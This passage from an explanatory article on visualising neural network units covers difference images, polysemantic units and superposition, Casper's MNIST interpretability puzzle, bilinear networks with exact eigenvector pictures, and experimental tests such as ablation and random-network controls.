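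The part of the activation-weighted average that depends on the unit is proportional to this covariance, so the picture for a mixture of units is a mixture of their pictures. If every unit's picture is made of pieces of digits, every mixture's picture will be too. The difference image of a random direction is therefore a useful control. If a unit's picture is no clearer than the control, it is not evidence that the unit is special.

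Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a stricter test in *Network Dissection* and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They counted a filter as a detector of a concept if the overlap between the regions where it was most active and the regions labelled with that concept was more than 4% of their combined area. They then rotated the layer, which replaced every filter with a random mixture of all 256. The number of concepts that had a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information.

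This is probably because ReLU acts on each unit separately, which favours aligning features with units. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that rotation made units less interpretable in a normal ResNet-50, but not in a version without the activation function. A unit in a ReLU layer is therefore better to visualise than a random direction, though it may still respond to more than one thing.

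### Polysemantic units and superposition

AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a unit that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no known feature in common. The leading explanation for such units is superposition, in which features share units.

Suppose a layer with two units represents cats, cars and dogs. The first unit outputs 1 for a cat or a car, and the second outputs 1 for a cat or a dog. The first unit's activating set contains both cats and cars, so its difference image superimposes them. But the sum of the two units is 2 for cats and 1 for cars and dogs, so ranking images by the sum puts only cats at the top. Ranking them by the first unit minus the second puts cars at the top and dogs at the bottom.

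The arrangement fails if a car and a dog appear together, because both units then output 1, as they do for a cat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that superposition works when few features are present at once and the network can tolerate small errors. Rare features are therefore the most likely to share units.

An analyst can make a difference image for any direction v by ranking the images by φ(x)·v instead of by one unit's value. Good directions are hard to find. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for them in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each of the layer's 256 filter maps, which gave 256 numbers per image, then clustered images with similar activations and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction by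 how similar its top five images were to one another, using software that approximates human judgements of similarity.

The cluster directions scored higher than the units and the directions from several other methods. A second test ran software on the two-choice task that Zimmermann and colleagues had given to people, with only the top nine images as references. The software did better with cluster directions at every level of difficulty, and the advantage was largest when it compared images only by colour. The sum of two units was usually less interpretable than the better of the two, but for a good fraction of pairs it was more interpretable.

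These results suggest that a picture for each unit can miss clearer patterns in the same layer, but the evidence is limited. The human data used to check the software covered only single units, so no person judged the cluster directions. The software's judgements matched people's only moderately well, and only in early layers. A cluster centre also has a built-in advantage, since it points towards a group of images that the layer already represents similarly. Klindt and colleagues found a gap between clusters and units in untrained networks too, so training cannot fully explain the gap.

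Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to find directions. These networks learn to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a long list of directions. In a small pilot, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared 100 such directions with 100 randomly chosen units, and an automated rater scored the directions as substantially more coherent. The improvement may be smaller on MNIST, because clusters in a late layer would mostly follow the ten digits, and their difference images would mostly compare one digit with the rest.

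### A puzzle with a known answer

In 2023, Stephen Casper set a puzzle that shows where averages would succeed and fail. He trained a small convolutional network to sort MNIST images into two groups by a secret rule, and challenged others to find it. The only substantial hint was one image of the digit 1. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that images very similar to this one, or to its inverse, got the label 1, while images in between got the label 0.

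Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, confirmed the solution and gave the exact rule. It uses the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between an image's pixels and the template's. Small and large distances mean label 1, and medium distances mean label 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had instead used the dot product of the image with the template minus 0.5. The two measures are almost equivalent. If a template pixel t is either 0 or 1, then |x − t| = x + t − 2xt, and adding this up over all the pixels gives

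L1 distance = T − 2z, where z = x·(t − ½)

and T is the number of white pixels in the template. The score z is half the ink on the template minus half the ink elsewhere. No MNIST digit looks like a black 1 on a white background, so in practice the low scores belong to digits with a lot of ink outside the template. The most extreme example the solvers found was a 0.

A difference image for the network's output would largely cancel out, because label 1 includes both high-scoring and low-scoring images. In the solvers' account, about 17,000 of the 60,000 training images have high scores and about 14,000 have low scores, all with label 1. The other 29,000 have label 0. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average score is 0.063σ above the overall mean for label 1 and 0.067σ below it for label 0. The gap between these averages is 0.13σ, compared with 2.51σ between the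 averages for high-scoring and low-scoring images. By the formula for a weighted sum of Gaussian pixels, the output's difference image would have about 5% of the contrast of a difference image between the high-scoring and low-scoring groups.

The faint picture that remains would be misleading. Because the high-scoring images outnumber the low-scoring ones, it would resemble the template, and with its colours stretched it would look like the picture of an ordinary detector of 1s. Sampling error would be too small to reveal the problem. At a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 with z, the difference would be 0.02, or eight standard errors with this many images. Real digits don't follow a bell curve, so the strength of the remaining picture would differ, and using only the top few per cent of outputs could make one extreme dominate.

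The hidden units would not have this problem. Of the 200 units in the layer before the output, the solvers reported that 48 detected similarity to the template, 31 detected similarity to its inverse, and 121 did nothing useful. Each useful unit's activation rises or falls with z, so the images that activate it most and least lie at opposite ends of z's range and do not cancel. Optimised images of these units did show 1s and inverse 1s. A difference image of an inverse detector would probably look more like a broad 0 with a blue stroke down the middle, because it is made only from images of digits.

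Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their account by changing the units' activations. They first set the detectors to zero, which gave a confusing result. The inverse detectors normally rest below zero, so this raised their activations, and the network labelled almost every image 1. They then set each detector to its lowest value in the dataset. Disabling the inverse detectors reduced the network to guessing on images that resembled the inverse, but hardly affected images that resembled the template. Disabling the template detectors had the opposite effect.

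The strictest test replaced activations with ones from other images wherever this should make no difference according to the account. A useless unit could take its value from any image. An inactive detector could take its value only from an image for which it should also be inactive, and an active detector only from an image with a similar score. When scores had to match within 1%, the network still gave 93% to 94% of images the same label with all these replacements made at once. The rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

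Casper considers this a clear success for studying a network's internals, but regrets the hint, which let one person find the rule just by experimenting with inputs and outputs. The puzzle also shows why it is useful to make difference images for several layers, since the image at the output can be blank or faint even when two groups of hidden units have strong images.

### Reading the weights

The simplest comparison is between a first-layer unit's difference image D and its weights w. Averaging w·x over each set of images and subtracting gives an identity that holds for any images, Gaussian or not:

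w·D = z̄A − z̄I,

where z̄A and z̄I are the mean pre-activations of the activating and inhibiting sets. Multiplying the two pictures pixel by pixel therefore divides this gap among the pixels. For the earlier two-pixel unit, with weights (1, −0.5) and the difference image (3.14, 1.57), the products are 3.14 and −0.79, which add up to 2.35. The negative product marks a pixel that is red in the picture but lowers the unit's value. A picture with many strongly negative products owes much of its appearance to correlated pixels.

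For deeper units, the products of weights along different paths can cancel, much as images can cancel in an average. *Visualizing Weights* describes boundary detectors in InceptionV1 that respond to a border between fine texture and smooth areas, whichever side the texture is on. Fine texture on a given side excites some of the units that feed into a detector and inhibits others. These effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so fine texture appears to have no influence. *Visualizing Weights* suggests looking at the gradient for a particular image instead.

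Dou, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding neural network through neuron level visualization*, do something close to this with a method called Neural Network Scanner. It makes a picture for every unit from a single input image:

1. Split the image into one picture per pixel, each black except at that pixel.
2. For each first-layer unit, add up these pictures, multiplying each by the unit's weight for that pixel.
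3. If the unit's activation is zero, replace its picture with a blank one.
4. Repeat for the next layer, using the pictures from the layer below and the weights between the layers.

In a ReLU network, this gives each pixel a value equal to its brightness times the unit's gradient at that pixel. If the network has no biases, these values add up to the unit's pre-activation, so the picture exactly accounts for the unit's response to one image, which an average over hundreds of images cannot do.

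Dou and colleagues applied this method to an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 500 units. The pictures of its units always showed the outline of the input digit, and were much closer to that digit than to others. Dou and colleagues concluded that units in fully connected layers do not learn fixed features. But a black pixel has a brightness of zero, so it stays at zero in every picture whatever the weights are, and even a unit with random weights would give a picture in the shape of the input. The units may well have fixed responses that this method cannot show, such as inhibition by ink in an area that the input leaves black.

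In their convolutional network, the pictures from the first two layers were about as far from the input digit as from any other digit, and they took this as a sign of fixed features. But each of these units covers only a small area, which could produce the same result, because a picture with only a few coloured pixels doesn't resemble any particular digit.

### Networks with exact pictures

ReLU is the main obstacle to reading a deeper layer from its weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid it by changing the network. A bilinear unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together, with no other nonlinear function. Let the two sums for unit a be wₐ·x and vₐ·x, and let uₐ be the weight from that unit to an output. The output is then

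y = Σ uₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx, with Q = ½ Σ uₐ(wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ).

The matrix Q has one entry for every pair of inputs and describes the output completely. Its eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, split the output into separate terms:

y = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)².

Each eigenvector can be displayed as an image. An input image that matches it raises the output if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. Because the match is squared, the input can match either the positive or the negative regions of the eigenvector, and the eigenvector's overall sign is arbitrary. For example, a unit that multiplies two pixels has one eigenvector proportional to (1, 1), with an eigenvalue of ½, and another proportional to (1, −1), with an eigenvalue of −½. Its output is high when both pixels are bright and low when they differ.

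Stein's lemma gives what averaging would show in such a network. The gradient of y is 2Qx, so for Gaussian images with mean image m,

Cov(x, y) = 2SQm,

where S is the pixel covariance. An activation-weighted average therefore compresses all the eigenvectors into one picture, and leaves out any eigenvector that has no overlap with the mean image. For two independent pixels with equal means and variances, the unit that multiplies them gives the same picture, apart from scale, as a unit that adds them. Comparing covariances works better. The activation-weighted covariance changes by 2SQS, and whitening on both sides recovers Q. Bilinear networks would thus be a good place to test averaging methods, because the right answer is known even beyond a single weighted sum.

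Pearce and colleagues trained small bilinear networks on MNIST. The network's first step is linear in the pixels, so the eigenvectors convert exactly into images. For most digits, the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue showed a typical stroke or the whole digit. For the digit 5, the top two eigenvectors detected the upper horizontal stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the lower part. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues were harder to interpret, but included a curve in the upper right that would suggest another digit.

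Few of the eigenvectors matter, since keeping only a handful for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Retraining the network from different starting weights produced top eigenvectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 to the earlier ones. Training on noisy images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Without the noise, some concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the frame, where a difference image would show almost nothing because ink is rare there.

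They also trained a bilinear network on a version of Casper's puzzle. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the template in one colour and its surroundings in the other. Squaring an image's match to this eigenvector makes the output high at both extremes, a relationship that subtracting average images cancels out. The network needed biases to learn the threshold between the labels. The eigenvector method could not have solved the original puzzle, because that puzzle's network was not bilinear.

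The main limitation of the approach is that it requires a change of architecture, though *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), which introduced it, says that fine-tuning can convert some existing language models. In deeper networks, an analyst also needs to know which output directions are worth examining. The eigenvectors are mathematically exact, but Pearce and colleagues point out that each one isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning. They are also at right angles to one another by definition, and a network's features may not be.

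### Testing a difference image

Most networks are not bilinear, so an analyst usually has to test a difference image by experiment. Four tests are practical on a small network, and each can refute a different claim about the image. It is best to decide what would count as failure before looking at the results.

The simplest test is to predict the unit's values on images that weren't used to make the picture. The analyst takes the dot product of D with each of the 10,000 MNIST test images and correlates the results with the unit's pre-activations across all the images, including those in the middle of the ranking. A low correlation refutes the claim that the picture works as a template for the unit, although D may still be a correct summary of the two sets. A high correlation isn't enough, because a prediction based only on the unit's average for each digit may do as well. To support a claim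 that the unit responds to a particular stroke, D must also predict how images of the same digit rank by the unit's pre-activation.

*Position* (2026) warns that an explanation can give an illusion of understanding if researchers validate it only on the kind of data that produced it. The MNIST test set is very similar to the training set, so the analyst should repeat the test with digits that are thicker, shifted or from another source.

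Correlated pixels can still produce good predictions, so the next test is to change the images. Adding D to an image always raises a first-layer unit's pre-activation, by w·D = z̄A − z̄I, so the result can't count against the picture. A better test is to add separate parts of the picture, such as one red region or one blue region. In the two-pixel example, adding the whole picture, scaled to length one, raises the unit's value by 0.67, but brightening only the second pixel by one lowers it by 0.5, which refutes the claim that the red second pixel excites the unit.

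For deeper units, even adding the whole picture can fail. Its effect should be compared with that of patterns of equal strength, such as another unit's difference image or the same pixels in random order. Pearce and colleagues used shuffled patterns when they added masks derived from eigenvectors to MNIST digits. A mask for the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than shuffled versions did, and made the network classify more images as 3s. For a network trained without noise, they also built masks using only edge pixels that fewer than 1% of images use.

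If erasing a red region lowers the unit's value, the cause may simply be the loss of ink, so the analyst should also erase the same amount of ink elsewhere for comparison. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a region that is already black cannot get darker. Blue regions are therefore best tested by adding ink.

The third test, ablation, measures whether the unit affects the network's accuracy. The analyst fixes the unit's activation at one value for all images and records the accuracy for each digit. Suppose the picture shows the top stroke of a 5, and someone claims that the network uses the unit to recognise 5s. Ablation should then cause errors on 5s. If it doesn't, either the unit isn't needed or other units do the same job. Ablating similar units together can help distinguish these cases. Ablation does not test whether the unit responds to the stroke.

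A clear picture is a poor guide to importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was for one class, using

(μmax − μother)/(μmax + μother),

where μmax is the unit's mean activation for its preferred class and μother is its mean for all the others. In an MNIST network with two hidden layers, selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage caused by ablating the unit. Many highly selective units had almost no effect. In a CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less.

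Removing a unit (ablation) can reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units matter for the accuracy of particular classes, and that units are more specialised in this way than random directions. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablation shows only whether a trained network uses a selective unit, not whether it had to learn one.

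The value at which the analyst fixes the unit also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its mean did more damage than fixing it at zero, and in Casper's puzzle zero was the misleading choice. Trying zero, the unit's minimum and values from other images would show whether the conclusion depends on the value chosen.

Finally, the analyst should repeat the prediction and image-editing tests on an untrained network, comparing the scores as well as the pictures. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common scores for sparse autoencoders did not always separate trained language models from random ones. If difference images predict random units' values just as well, a high score does not show what the network has learned. Ablation is uninformative on an untrained network because its accuracy is already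 at chance. The analyst can instead randomise only the layer that contains the unit, retrain the layers above it, and test whether ablating the new units lowers accuracy as much as ablating the original ones did.
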